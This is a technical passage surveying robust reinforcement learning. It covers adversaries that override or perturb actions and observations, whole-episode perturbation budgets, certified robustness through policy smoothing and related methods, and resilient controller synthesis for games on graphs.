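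The set is $s$-rectangular, since the adversary chooses separately in each state but its choice there affects all of the agent's actions together. With such sets the agent may have to randomise, but Tessler and colleagues prove that a stationary, deterministic policy is always optimal here. The agent doesn't need to randomise because its choice appears only in the first term of the equation for $V(s)$ and the adversary's only in the second. The same $b$ does the most damage whatever the agent intended, so the adversary would gain nothing from seeing the intended action first. It gains nothing from memory either, because it cannot choose when it gets control and, unlike an adversary with a fixed number of overrides, cannot save them for later.

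This model is attractive in practice because a designer has to supply only the number $\alpha$, or a value $\alpha(s)$ for each state, instead of a whole uncertainty set. (The route example uses $\alpha(s)=0$ at A.) However, the resulting uncertainty set contains only outcomes that some available action can produce. If no command can make the robot fall at B2, the model cannot represent wet rock there that makes it fall.

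The equation for $V(s)$ assumes known transition probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, work out how much data an agent needs when it has to learn them. Their agent practises in a simulator and carries out the adversary's part itself, by taking a harmful action with probability $\alpha$. It maintains an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the value, and the gap between them bounds, with high probability, how far the current policy is from the best robust one. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, getting within a small error $\eta$ of the best robust value takes on the order of

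$$\frac{SAH^3}{\eta^2}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning an ordinary MDP takes equally many, so robustness to overrides costs essentially no extra data. The general methods for two-player games that they compare need more by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$.

### Disturbing every action a little

In the second model, the outcome depends on the two choices together, and the best policy may have to randomise. Tessler and colleagues show this with a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the reward is $(1-2\alpha)^2$. Choosing −1 is no better, and no other fixed action is either. But if the agent tosses a fair coin between 1 and −1, its expected reward is

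$$\tfrac12\big((1-\alpha)+\alpha b\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(-(1-\alpha)+\alpha b\big)^2=(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2b^2,$$

which is at least $(1-\alpha)^2$ for every $b$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the coin toss guarantees 0.81 and the best fixed action only 0.64. At $\alpha=0.5$ the figures are 0.25 and 0.

This model is also $s$-rectangular, so the coin toss helps only if the adversary must choose $b$ before seeing how the coin landed. Whether that is realistic depends on the disturbance. An unexpected load on a robot arm doesn't react to the latest command, but an intruder who has broken into the controller could read the command before choosing $b$.

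### The experiments of 2019

Tessler and colleagues tested both models on robots simulated in MuJoCo. They trained two neural networks together, one for the agent and one for the adversary, using a variant of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns a deterministic policy. A deterministic policy is a compromise for the blending model, since the best policy there may be random. Their convergence proof covers only the override model with exact computation.

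Tessler and colleagues tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and used $\alpha=0.1$ for both models on the other tasks. In most of those tasks, both methods beat plain DDPG when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced some of the agent's. Both kinds of training also improved performance without any disturbance, which Tessler and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect. The tests used random disturbances and altered masses, so they don't measure the worst case the theory addresses.

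Training with overrides produced a worse policy than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum, where the agent has to balance a pole. This may be because an adversary that controls the action a tenth of the time makes the task unsolvable. Small changes in the settings also radically changed the results for the blending model. Although the theory of the override model treats the agent and the adversary symmetrically, the results got worse when the adversary had more training steps than the agent.

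Policies trained this way still lack guarantees. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for simulating public policy, uses the blending model to represent people who defy government directives, such as lockdown violators. It acknowledges that no theoretical bounds exist once neural networks approximate the MDP.

### Training against an optimal action adversary

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does away with the adversary's network. In its model the adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the action, with no component larger than $\epsilon$. For a policy $\pi$, the value under the best such adversary satisfies

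$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges. A network can learn $Q_{\text{adv}}$ from the agent's ordinary experience, without new episodes with an attacker, because finding the minimum requires only a search over $\delta$. The search takes 15 to 20 gradient steps.

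With exact computation, alternating between this evaluation and improving the policy never lowers the worst-case value. The practical versions, OA-PPO and OA-TD3, extend PPO and TD3, a successor to DDPG. Each trains the policy on a weighted combination of its ordinary objective and $Q_{\text{adv}}$, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. When the two objectives' gradients conflict, OA-TD3 removes from each the part that opposes the other.

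The table gives scores without attack and under the strongest of four attacks. That attack uses the perturbation that minimises a $Q_{\text{adv}}$ trained for the policy under test. Actions range from −1 to 1, and $\epsilon$ was 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other tasks. For the 2019 methods, each figure is the better of the two models' results.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 trained with random noise | 2019 methods | OA-TD3 |
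|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest score in every column of the comparison, but it is hardly robust. The strongest attack still reduces its score by more than half on Ant and by about three quarters on the other three robots. On those three, its lead over the next-best method under that attack is smaller than the standard errors. Its lead is clearer against a weaker attack based on ordinary $Q$ values (7,786 against 6,379 for noise training on HalfCheetah). OA-PPO has a more convincing result on Hopper, where it scored 2,575 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,473 for plain PPO. As with attacks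 on observations, all these scores are only upper bounds on the robust value.

The low scores of the 2019 methods on Ant and HalfCheetah are hard to reconcile with the original finding that such training helps even without disturbance. Tuning may explain some of the gap, since the blending model was so sensitive to its settings. OA-TD3 is slower to train, taking 5.4 hours instead of 1.9 for the same number of training steps on Walker2d.

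The paper lists two limitations: it covers only continuous control, and it assumes that the adversary's strength stays constant throughout an episode. Schott and colleagues address the second with reward-preserving attacks, which aren't specific to actions. They train a network to estimate how much return remains achievable at each attack size, and use it to set the size at every step. Policies trained this way handled a range of attack sizes better than policies trained at a fixed or randomly drawn size, and maintained their performance when there was no attack.

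#### Faults that last a whole episode

The disturbance from a worn motor persists from one step to the next. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) studied faults that scale each joint's torque by a factor that stays fixed for the episode. They searched for the most harmful combination of factors, allowing changes of up to 30% on Hopper and HalfCheetah and up to 50% on Ant.

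Ayabe and colleagues started with policies trained only on recorded data, which were very fragile. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, such a policy scored 111.1 on Hopper without a fault and 13.7 with an adversarial fault. On Ant, the score dropped from 119.9 to −21.0. They explain that training on recordings keeps a policy close to the recorded actions, while compensating for a weak motor may require commands outside the recordings. Further training in the simulator with adversarial faults raised the scores under attack to 83.5 on Hopper and 91.6 on Ant.

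Hopper policies trained with random faults scored 102.5 without a fault but only 57.4 with an adversarial one. Those trained with adversarial faults scored 84.3 and 83.5 in the same two tests. Because the fault stays the same throughout an episode, these scores don't measure performance against an attacker who adjusts the interference as the robot moves.

### Partial control of another agent

An attacker who can't touch a system's sensors or motors may still influence something else in its surroundings. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) give the example of an attacker who uses a commercial drone to interfere with air traffic control radar. Earlier work assumed that the attacker fully controls another agent in the victim's environment. In Liu and colleagues' model, the attacker controls that agent with probability $\alpha$ at each step, and otherwise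 the agent follows its normal policy. This is the override rule of Tessler and colleagues, except that the attacker overrides the other agent's actions instead of the victim's.

They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack changes the victim's value by at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The possible loss grows in proportion to the adversary's degree of control, and rapidly with the effective length of the task. The paper acknowledges that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is informative only when $\alpha$ is below 0.005. The very similar bound of Zhang and colleagues for false observations is also informative only for small disturbances at that $\gamma$.

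A direct argument gives a tighter bound. Until the attacker first gets control, everything happens as it would without an attack. From then on the victim loses at most 1 per step. The probability that the attacker has had control by step $t$, counting from 0, is $1-(1-\alpha)^{t+1}$, so the loss is at most

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\alpha)^{t+1}\big]=\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\alpha\gamma)}.$$

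At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this bound is 9.1, compared with 20 from the first bound. At $\alpha=0.01$, it is 50, while the first bound gives an uninformative 200. No better bound holds for all tasks, because in some tasks a single override ends all rewards.

In most tasks an override does less harm than that. On the long route with $\alpha=0.1$, the same reasoning guarantees a success probability of only $0.9^2\times0.9216\approx0.746$, which is the probability that the robot succeeds without any override. The actual success probability is 0.897. A bound that depends only on the degree of control can't reflect the robot's good chance of recovering on the ledge.

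Finding the most robust victim is harder here than in the original override model. The two agents act at the same time and the outcome depends on both actions, so the equation no longer splits into one term for each side. Alternating or simultaneous training can cycle instead of converging. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues let the attacker learn much faster than the victim, so the victim always trains against something close to its current worst case. They prove that the victim's worst-case performance, averaged over training, then approaches the best achievable. The proof covers policies stored as tables and requires the starting states to give adequate access to the rest of the task.

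They tested the method on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and on RoboSumo, in which simulated robots wrestle. In poker, victims trained against a sufficiently fast attacker were harder to exploit than victims trained at equal speeds. In RoboSumo, they trained new attackers against the finished victims, with control probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The attackers did worst against victims trained with the two-speed method, which also beat training by self-play.

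Partial control can also make an attack harder to notice. In RoboSumo, an attacker with a control probability of 0.2 changed the distribution of observed states much less than a full-control attacker with the same winning rate. A defender watching for strange behaviour may therefore miss the partial-control attacker.

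## One perturbation budget for a whole episode

An adversary with a total budget, unlike one with a per-step bound, does best to save its disturbances for the steps where they reduce the agent's total reward the most. In the video game Pong, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is at the other end of the screen, but it can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

### Choosing which steps to attack

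Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state the adversary's problem for an episode of $L$ steps. For each step $t$ it chooses a switch $b_t$, which is 0 or 1, and a change $\delta_t$, so that the agent observes $s_t+b_t\delta_t$. It tries to minimise the agent's expected return subject to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}b_t\le\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is much smaller than $L$.

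There are $2^L$ ways to set the switches, and each disturbance can change everything the agent observes later. In a small MDP with known transition probabilities, one can still compute the best attack by adding the number of remaining disturbances to the state, as with a budget on model deviations. This computation is infeasible for the agents Lin and colleagues attacked, which play Atari games from images, so they used a heuristic. Their adversary measures the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities. When the gap exceeds a threshold, it alters the image so that the agent takes the least likely action. On five games, this reduced the reward as much as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks.

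A better-timed attack might need far fewer disturbances still, because the rule can waste them on states where the policy strongly prefers one action but the choice barely affects the return.

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) limits the size of the disturbances instead of their number. The adversary changes numerical actions, such as motor torques. The per-step bound requires each disturbance to satisfy $\|\delta_t\|_p\le b$, while the joint budget requires all the disturbances in a window of $H$ steps to satisfy $\|\Delta\|_{p,q}\le B$ together. This mixed norm is the $p$-norm of each step's disturbance across the dimensions of the action, combined across time with a $q$-norm. The joint budget lets the adversary choose both which motors to disturb and when.

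If every step uses the full per-step allowance $b$, the mixed norm is $bH^{1/q}$. A joint budget of that size permits every attack the per-step bound permits, plus attacks that exceed $b$ at some steps, so the best attack under it is at least as damaging. With $q=1$, $b=0.1$ and $H=10$, the adversary could put a disturbance of 1.0 into a single step. Lee and colleagues found their joint-budget attack significantly more damaging than the per-step attack for the same total resources. However, the joint-budget attacker also simulated the agent's next steps, while the per-step attacker chose each disturbance without planning later ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

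### Test-time resilience

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, define the test-time resilience of a policy as the smallest number of perturbations that causes the largest possible loss of return. They define test-time robustness as the largest loss an adversary can cause with at most $\delta_{\max}$ perturbations.

Behzadan and Hsu measure both by training a second agent as the attacker. At each step, the attacker either does nothing or makes the target take the action with the lowest estimated value. It loses 1 point of reward for each intervention, and at the end of the episode it receives whatever return the target failed to earn. They tested this on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps and earns 1 point per step. They attacked one policy trained with each of three standard algorithms.

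| Policy | Perturbations used in tests | Return lost in tests | Return lost with 5 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488 | 224 |

The poles fell after about 9 to 12 steps, and the attacker intervened in most of those steps. The resilience figures are so similar because they mostly reflect how quickly an attacker can topple a pole. A budget of five perturbations separates the policies much better, with DQN losing over 90% of the maximum return and A2C less than half.

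Resilience can also differ from the breaking point, because resilience requires the worst possible outcome. If the specification is an average return above 100, five perturbations are enough to make the DQN policy violate it, although the policy's measured resilience is about seven.

If a trained attacker succeeds with seven perturbations, seven is an upper bound on the minimum needed. Fewer might be enough, because training may have settled on an inferior strategy, as Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge. They nevertheless call the measured number a "loose lower bound", apparently because they assume that every perturbation forces the action the attacker wants. A real attacker, who has to force that action by slightly altering sensor readings, may need more perturbations. The measured number would be a lower bound for a real attacker if the trained attacker were optimal, but nobody has shown that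 it is. The real attacker's minimum could therefore be higher or lower than the measured number.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, provide a certificate for a whole-episode budget, meaning a proved lower bound on performance against every adversary within it. Their adversary adds a disturbance $\epsilon_t$ to the observation at each step, subject to

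$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}\le B.$$

As in a state-adversarial MDP, the adversary does not change the true state, but it is adaptive and can divide the budget across the episode in any way. Because the budget limits the sum of the squared disturbance sizes, one disturbance of size $B$ uses as much of it as 100 disturbances of size $B/10$.

The defence is to add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of every observation before the policy receives it. Suppose that without an adversary the smoothed policy achieves some outcome, such as reaching a goal, with probability at least $p$. Kumar and colleagues prove that against any adversary within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

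$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The formula doesn't include the episode's length, the number of sensors or the policy's inner workings, and it holds even if the environment isn't Markov.

For $p=0.95$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.645. With $B=\sigma$, the guarantee is $\Phi(0.645)$, or about 0.74. It stays above 0.7 for budgets up to about $1.12\sigma$ and above 0.5 for budgets up to about $1.645\sigma$.

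The same theorem also bounds the average return. If the return $R$ is never negative, its average is the integral of $P(R\ge x)$ over all thresholds $x\ge 0$, so applying the theorem at each threshold and integrating the results gives the bound.

More noise reduces $B/\sigma$ but also makes the agent perform worse, so the best $\sigma$ depends on $B$. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability 0.99 at $\sigma=0.2$ and 0.90 at $\sigma=0.4$. The smaller $\sigma$ gives the better guarantee at $B=0.2$ (0.91 versus 0.78), but the larger one does at $B=0.6$ (0.41 versus 0.25).

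### Why one large disturbance is the worst case

For image classifiers, the corresponding proof compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the true image and the other on the altered one. This comparison breaks down when an agent acts repeatedly. Its actions reveal something about the noise already drawn, and the adversary can use that to choose the next disturbance. The attacked, noisy observations then no longer follow a Gaussian distribution of the same shape. Kumar and colleagues solve this problem in several steps:

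1. Randomising doesn't help the adversary. Among the choices it might make at random, at least one is no better for the agent than the average, so it can always make that one.
2. For a given deterministic adversary, they ask which outcome of probability $p$ would suffer most. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, this outcome consists of the histories whose probability falls most, in relative terms, under attack.
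3. They then consider the last two steps at which the adversary acts. Given everything that came before, the disturbances shift the centre of a Gaussian, and only the length of the shift affects the worst-case probability. The adversary can therefore move all its remaining budget to the earlier step, and into a single coordinate, without changing that probability.
4. Repeating this moves the whole budget into one coordinate of the first observation.

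The problem is now one-dimensional. The worst-affected outcome occurs whenever the noise in that coordinate stays below a threshold. Without an attack, this has probability $p$, so the threshold is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The attack shifts the noise by $B$, which leaves a margin of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)-B$. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the formula.

The bound is tight, so no better guarantee can follow from $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$ alone. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which the agent wins if a single noisy reading is below a threshold. In this game, the adversary reduces the probability of winning to exactly the guaranteed value.

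For a particular task, however, the bound may be very loose, and using the whole budget at the first step may be a poor attack. In the route example, a false reading can at worst make the robot choose the short route at A, so its success probability never drops below 0.90. At $B=\sigma$ the formula guarantees only 0.66, because the only fact about the task it uses is the undisturbed success probability of 0.9216.

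### Certificates in four environments

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, on Mountain Car (where an underpowered car has to get up a hill) and on the Atari games Pong and Freeway. They shortened Pong to a single round, which usually takes roughly 100 steps, and stopped Freeway after 250 steps. The agents trained with noise too. To make the attack realistic, each disturbance to a frame lasted as long as the agent kept that frame in memory, and the adversary could not alter the frame again. The Atari games also added some randomness to how the agent's actions were carried out, because otherwise an agent could have memorised a winning sequence and ignored the screen.

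For each certificate, Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes without an adversary and computed a lower bound at 95% confidence. They also attacked ordinary agents with an attack that used its budget only when it could force an action with a sufficiently lower estimated value. On Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agent's certified score against any attack was higher than the ordinary agent's actual score under this one. Attacks on the smoothed agents reduced their scores much less than the certificates allow, and the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks weak.

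The number of episodes limits how large a budget can be certified. Even if an agent wins all 10,000 episodes, we can be 95% confident only that its success probability is at least about 0.9997. The guaranteed success probability then falls below one half at $B\approx3.43\sigma$, however good the agent is. Raising that limit to $4\sigma$ would take about 95,000 episodes without a single loss.

The certificates were useless on a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. Kumar and colleagues explain that the bound allows for an environment where one disturbance affects all later rewards, but each round of Pong depends only loosely on the previous ones. To do the same damage in each of $n$ rounds, an adversary needs $\sqrt n$ times the budget it needs for one. The noise that the agent can tolerate does not grow with $n$, so the certified budget does not keep up with the budget the adversary needs.

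Sampling error probably contributed as well. Consider a simplified game of 25 independent rounds, each won with probability 0.95, and a budget of $5\sigma$. The adversary does the most damage by splitting the budget evenly, at $\sigma$ per round. Applying the theorem to each round guarantees an average win rate of 0.74, and applying it to the exact distribution of the total score still guarantees an average win rate of about 0.63. But for full Pong, Kumar and colleagues estimated the distribution of scores with a method whose margin of error at 10,000 episodes is about 0.014. They therefore could not prove a probability higher than about 0.986 for reaching any score above the minimum, and at $5\sigma$ the theorem reduces that figure to less than 0.003.

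### Certifying each step or the whole episode

Earlier certificates for reinforcement learning covered one step at a time. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Lütjens, Everett and How that bounds the network's estimated value of each action over all permitted readings. This guarantees that the estimate is stable, but it doesn't guarantee the reward the agent collects. With the certificates of Zhang and colleagues, one uncertified action removes the guarantee on the score, even if the action is harmless, such as a move in Pong while the ball is far away. A whole-episode certificate allows some actions to change. It also covers continuous actions, which normally change a little with any change in the reading.

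Per-step certificates can still cover attacks that are far too large for policy smoothing. The certificate for SA-DQN on Pong allows every pixel to change by 1/255 of the brightness range at every step. On an 84 by 84 image, that change has an $L_2$ size of $84/255\approx0.33$, and over 100 frames the total $L_2$ size is about 3.3. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) used two noise levels for Atari games, the larger of which was $\sigma=0.1$ on the same scale, so the attack would require a certificate for $33\sigma$. At that noise level, even a policy that succeeds in all of 10,000 episodes keeps the guarantee above one half only up to a budget of about 0.34, which is barely enough to alter one frame in this way.

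On the other hand, changing a single pixel in one frame by 0.2 uses a total budget of only $2\sigma$ but is 51 times as large as the change the per-step certificate covers. Per-step certificates therefore suit constant, faint interference, such as sensor noise of known size, while policy smoothing suits rare disturbances that may be large.

CROP, a framework published in 2021, can certify the total reward as well as individual actions. One of its reward certificates relies on a limit to how fast the average return can change. As Wang and colleagues restate it, the average return of a smoothed policy changes by at most

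$$\frac{B}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

times the range of possible returns. For a success probability of 0.95 and $B=\sigma$, this guarantees only 0.15, compared with 0.74 from policy smoothing.

### Other norms and disturbed actions

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, extend reward certificates to other kinds of budget. They first use an $f$-divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, to work out how far an attack within the budget can move the distribution of the agent's histories. They then search all distributions within that distance for the one with the lowest average return. This search is a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns, and its solution is the certificate.

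For $L_2$ budgets, they report tighter certificates than policy smoothing on CartPole and especially on Freeway, and they argue that theirs are at least as tight in theory. That argument can't be right when the exact distribution of undisturbed returns is known. Some one-step game has the same distribution of returns, and in that game an adversary can lower the average return exactly to the value that policy smoothing guarantees, so no valid certificate based only on this distribution can be higher. If the reported bounds are valid, their advantage must come from how the two methods handle a limited number of episodes or thresholds.

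The extension to $L_1$ budgets, which limit the sum of all absolute changes, also adds less than it seems to. An attack with $L_1$ size at most $B$ also has $L_2$ size at most $B$, so policy smoothing already covers it. Mu and colleagues measure the effect of an $L_1$ attack by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any outcome. With Gaussian noise this is at most $2\Phi(B/2\sigma)-1$, or 0.38 at $B=\sigma$. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.95 when not attacked, this bound guarantees a success probability of only 0.57 under attack, whereas policy smoothing guarantees 0.74.

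Mu and colleagues' new certificate for actions assumes that an adversary can change the agent's action at only a limited number of steps, a limit known as an $L_0$ budget. Here the smoothed policy randomises its actions instead of its observations, so with a fixed probability it doesn't take the action it ranks highest. They computed certificates for CartPole, which has two actions, and found that more randomisation made the policy more robust.

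Randomised actions allow such a guarantee because they limit how much an override can raise the probability of failure. Suppose each of two actions always has a probability of at least 0.2. An override makes one of them certain, which multiplies the probability of any history by at most $1/0.2=5$. If the policy fails with probability 0.01 without an adversary, it fails with probability at most 0.05 after one override and at most 0.25 after two. It therefore succeeds with probability above 0.7 against two overrides, even if the adversary is adaptive and overrides the action after the policy has drawn it. After three overrides the bound exceeds 1, so there is no guarantee. The method is only practical for tasks in which an agent can often take actions it rates as worse and still almost never fail.

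### Training for better certificates

Because policy smoothing's bound is tight, a higher certificate from the same information requires a policy that performs better under noise. Wang and colleagues developed CAMP to train such policies for agents that choose among a finite list of actions. These agents are harder to mislead when their best action has a much higher estimated value than the next best, so CAMP rewards a large gap between the two. Rewarding the gap directly led the network to overestimate values. CAMP therefore trains a second network in the ordinary way and makes the first imitate its choices.

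Wang and colleagues computed certificates from 10,000 episodes per agent. In one CartPole setting, at $\sigma=0.4$ and budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, CAMP doubled the certified return compared with agents trained only with noise. It also did much better in simulated motorway driving, but its gains on Atari games were small. Training took about twice as long on most tasks.

The smallest gap a CAMP agent showed on CartPole over 10,000 games was still tiny, at most about 0.0002, so in some states a minute disturbance can change the action. A per-step certificate would fail in such a state, but the state has little effect on a whole-episode certificate if the agent can recover from the wrong action.

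Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure of performance that penalises variable returns. For a return $R$ and a negative number $\beta$, it is

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

which for small $\beta$ is approximately the average return plus $\beta/2$ times its variance. A more negative $\beta$ means stronger aversion to risk. They adapt the optimisation method of Mu and colleagues, and like them they assume that the adversary disturbs only the first observation. This assumption does no harm with the divergences they use. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues limits how much any adaptive attack can change the probability of any outcome, and that is enough to limit those divergences as well. Since the risk-averse measure never falls when returns rise, one could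 also certify it with policy smoothing alone, by applying the theorem at every threshold.

More usefully, they found that agents trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher certified performance than agents trained for average return alone on CartPole, a simulated lunar lander and a machine-maintenance problem. This was true even when the certificate was for average return, and the difference was largest for large budgets. On the lunar lander, certificates improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8.

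The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A machine wears out gradually, and repairing it costs 2 before it breaks down and 5 afterwards. The agent has only a noisy reading of the machine's condition. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, and Li and colleagues argue that this makes it more likely to make the same decision when the reading is wrong. If the agent is too risk-averse, the extra maintenance costs more than the added robustness is worth.

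## Counting the disturbances needed to make a policy fail

Behzadan and Hsu's trained attacker gives only an upper bound on the number of disturbances needed to make a policy fail. With a known, finite model of the task, one can compute the minimum exactly. Researchers in formal methods, who prove properties of systems from mathematical models, first did this for tasks without randomness and later for Markov decision processes.

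### Games without chance

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016), in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*, introduced the idea for controllers that have to keep a system out of unsafe states. They treat the task as a game on a graph, where the controller chooses which edge to follow in some states and its environment chooses in the others. The controller's states may also have disturbance edges. When a disturbance occurs, the system follows one of these instead of the edge the controller chose. They assume that disturbances are rare but don't model how likely they are.

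Each state gets a value, which is the smallest number of disturbances that can defeat even the best controller from there. A state with value 3 therefore tolerates two disturbances. One computes the values backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Give the value 0 to every unsafe state, and to every state from which the environment can force the system into one without any disturbance.
2. Give the value 1 to every remaining state with a disturbance edge to a state of value 0, and to every remaining state from which the environment can force the system into a state that already has a value.
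3. Continue in the same way with 2, 3 and so on, until a round adds no more states.
4. The states left over tolerate any number of disturbances, even infinitely many, because neither the environment nor a disturbance can move the system out of them against the controller's will.

A robot is on a walkway five tiles wide with a drop on either side. At each step it stays on its tile or moves to a neighbouring one, unless a gust pushes it one tile sideways instead. A tile's value is the smallest number of gusts that can blow the robot off from there, which is 1 for the outer tiles, 2 for the next ones and 3 for the middle. Three gusts in a row in the same direction blow the robot off from the middle, but three gusts spread further apart do no harm, because it can step back to the middle after each one. The values therefore count gusts with the worst timing, even though disturbances in the model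 are accidents and not an opponent's moves.

### Goals that force the controller to take risks

Doing very little can often keep a system safe, but it won't satisfy a requirement such as delivering coffee again and again. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended the method to such requirements. In one of its examples, the controller can avoid danger by staying in one state forever, but this violates the requirement. To meet it, the controller must move to a state where a single disturbance is fatal, so the first state also has the value 1.

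Their algorithm first gives the value 0 to the states where the controller loses without any disturbance. It then alternates between two updates. The disturbance update gives a state the value $k+1$ if it has a disturbance edge to a state of value $k$. The risk update gives a state the value $k$ if the environment can force the controller to either violate the requirement or enter a state of value at most $k$. Checking this means solving a game without disturbances in which entering one of those states also counts as losing.

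The number of ordinary games to solve grows linearly with the number of states, so handling disturbances adds polynomial overhead. For parity games, a standard form for requirements on endless behaviour, the total time is quasipolynomial, or slightly more than polynomial. This matches the best known bound for parity games without disturbances. The most resilient controller for a parity game needs no memory. Finite values are smaller than the number of states because the algorithm never skips a value.

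Some states have no finite value. Neider and colleagues divide these into states that tolerate any finite number of disturbances but not infinitely many, and states that tolerate infinitely many. Their example is a girl called Alice, whose father keeps sending her to a well with a clay jug. If she sends her younger brother instead, he may drop the jug, and one such accident is enough for her to lose. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry, which she can put up with any finite number of times but not forever. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. To find the states that tolerate infinitely many disturbances, Neider and colleagues give the environment control over all disturbances and solve the resulting ordinary game.

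The algorithm works only if the first part of a run, however long, never determines whether the controller meets the requirement. Suppose the controller loses once the system has visited a certain state more than five times, and only disturbances lead to that state. Without disturbances the controller wins from every state, so the algorithm finds no state of value 0 to start from and wrongly assigns no finite values. Including the visit count in each game state fixes this but makes the game larger.

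Controllers with the same value can still differ in how much danger they face. In another example from the same paper, the controller can wait in a safe state but must repeatedly leave it for one where a disturbance is fatal. All controllers that keep returning to the dangerous state have the same value. The longer a controller waits each time, the less often it enters that state, but it needs memory to count the steps. No finite amount of memory is best, since a controller with more can always wait longer.

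### Infinite graphs and continuous systems

A program with recursive function calls has infinitely many states, because its call stack can grow without limit. In *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann (2019) study how many disturbances, such as exceptions, such a program can withstand while still meeting a safety requirement. The number of states no longer limits the finite values, so the backwards computation may never end. They instead prove an upper bound on the starting state's value, if it is finite, and search up to that bound. The bound is doubly exponential in the size of the program's description, and the computation takes triply exponential time. If the stack is only a counter, finding the value is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be done with a polynomial amount of memory and is as hard as any problem that can.

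On some infinite graphs there is no most resilient controller. Suppose a robot chooses how many tiles from a drop to start and can't move farther away afterwards. If it starts $n$ tiles away, $n$ gusts blow it off. Some starting distance is safe against any given number of gusts, but no single distance is safe against every finite number. In a safety game this can happen only if some state offers infinitely many choices, and the states of a program with a call stack never do.

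Physical systems have continuous states and don't come with a list of disturbance edges. Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020) show how to generate one in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*. In their example, a robot fetches coffee in an office where somebody may have spilled water on the floor. No controller can do the job if the designer assumes water everywhere at all times, but if the designer ignores water, the robot may hit a door frame. They therefore specify a normal range of disturbance and a larger range for occasional spikes.

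The method divides the state space into cells and computes which cells the system can reach from each cell, for each control input, under normal disturbance. It then repeats the calculation with the larger disturbance range. Any transition that appears only in the second calculation becomes a disturbance edge. Each spike in the continuous system corresponds to at most one disturbance edge, so a controller that tolerates two disturbances on the graph tolerates at least two spikes in the continuous model. It may tolerate more, because the graph records only which cell the robot is in, not its exact position.

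One could instead assign small probabilities to the spikes and maximise the probability of success. Samuel and colleagues object that these probabilities are often hard to obtain. They also point out that a designer can't tell from a high probability of success whether the system is certain to succeed when there are no spikes.

### Adding chance to the model

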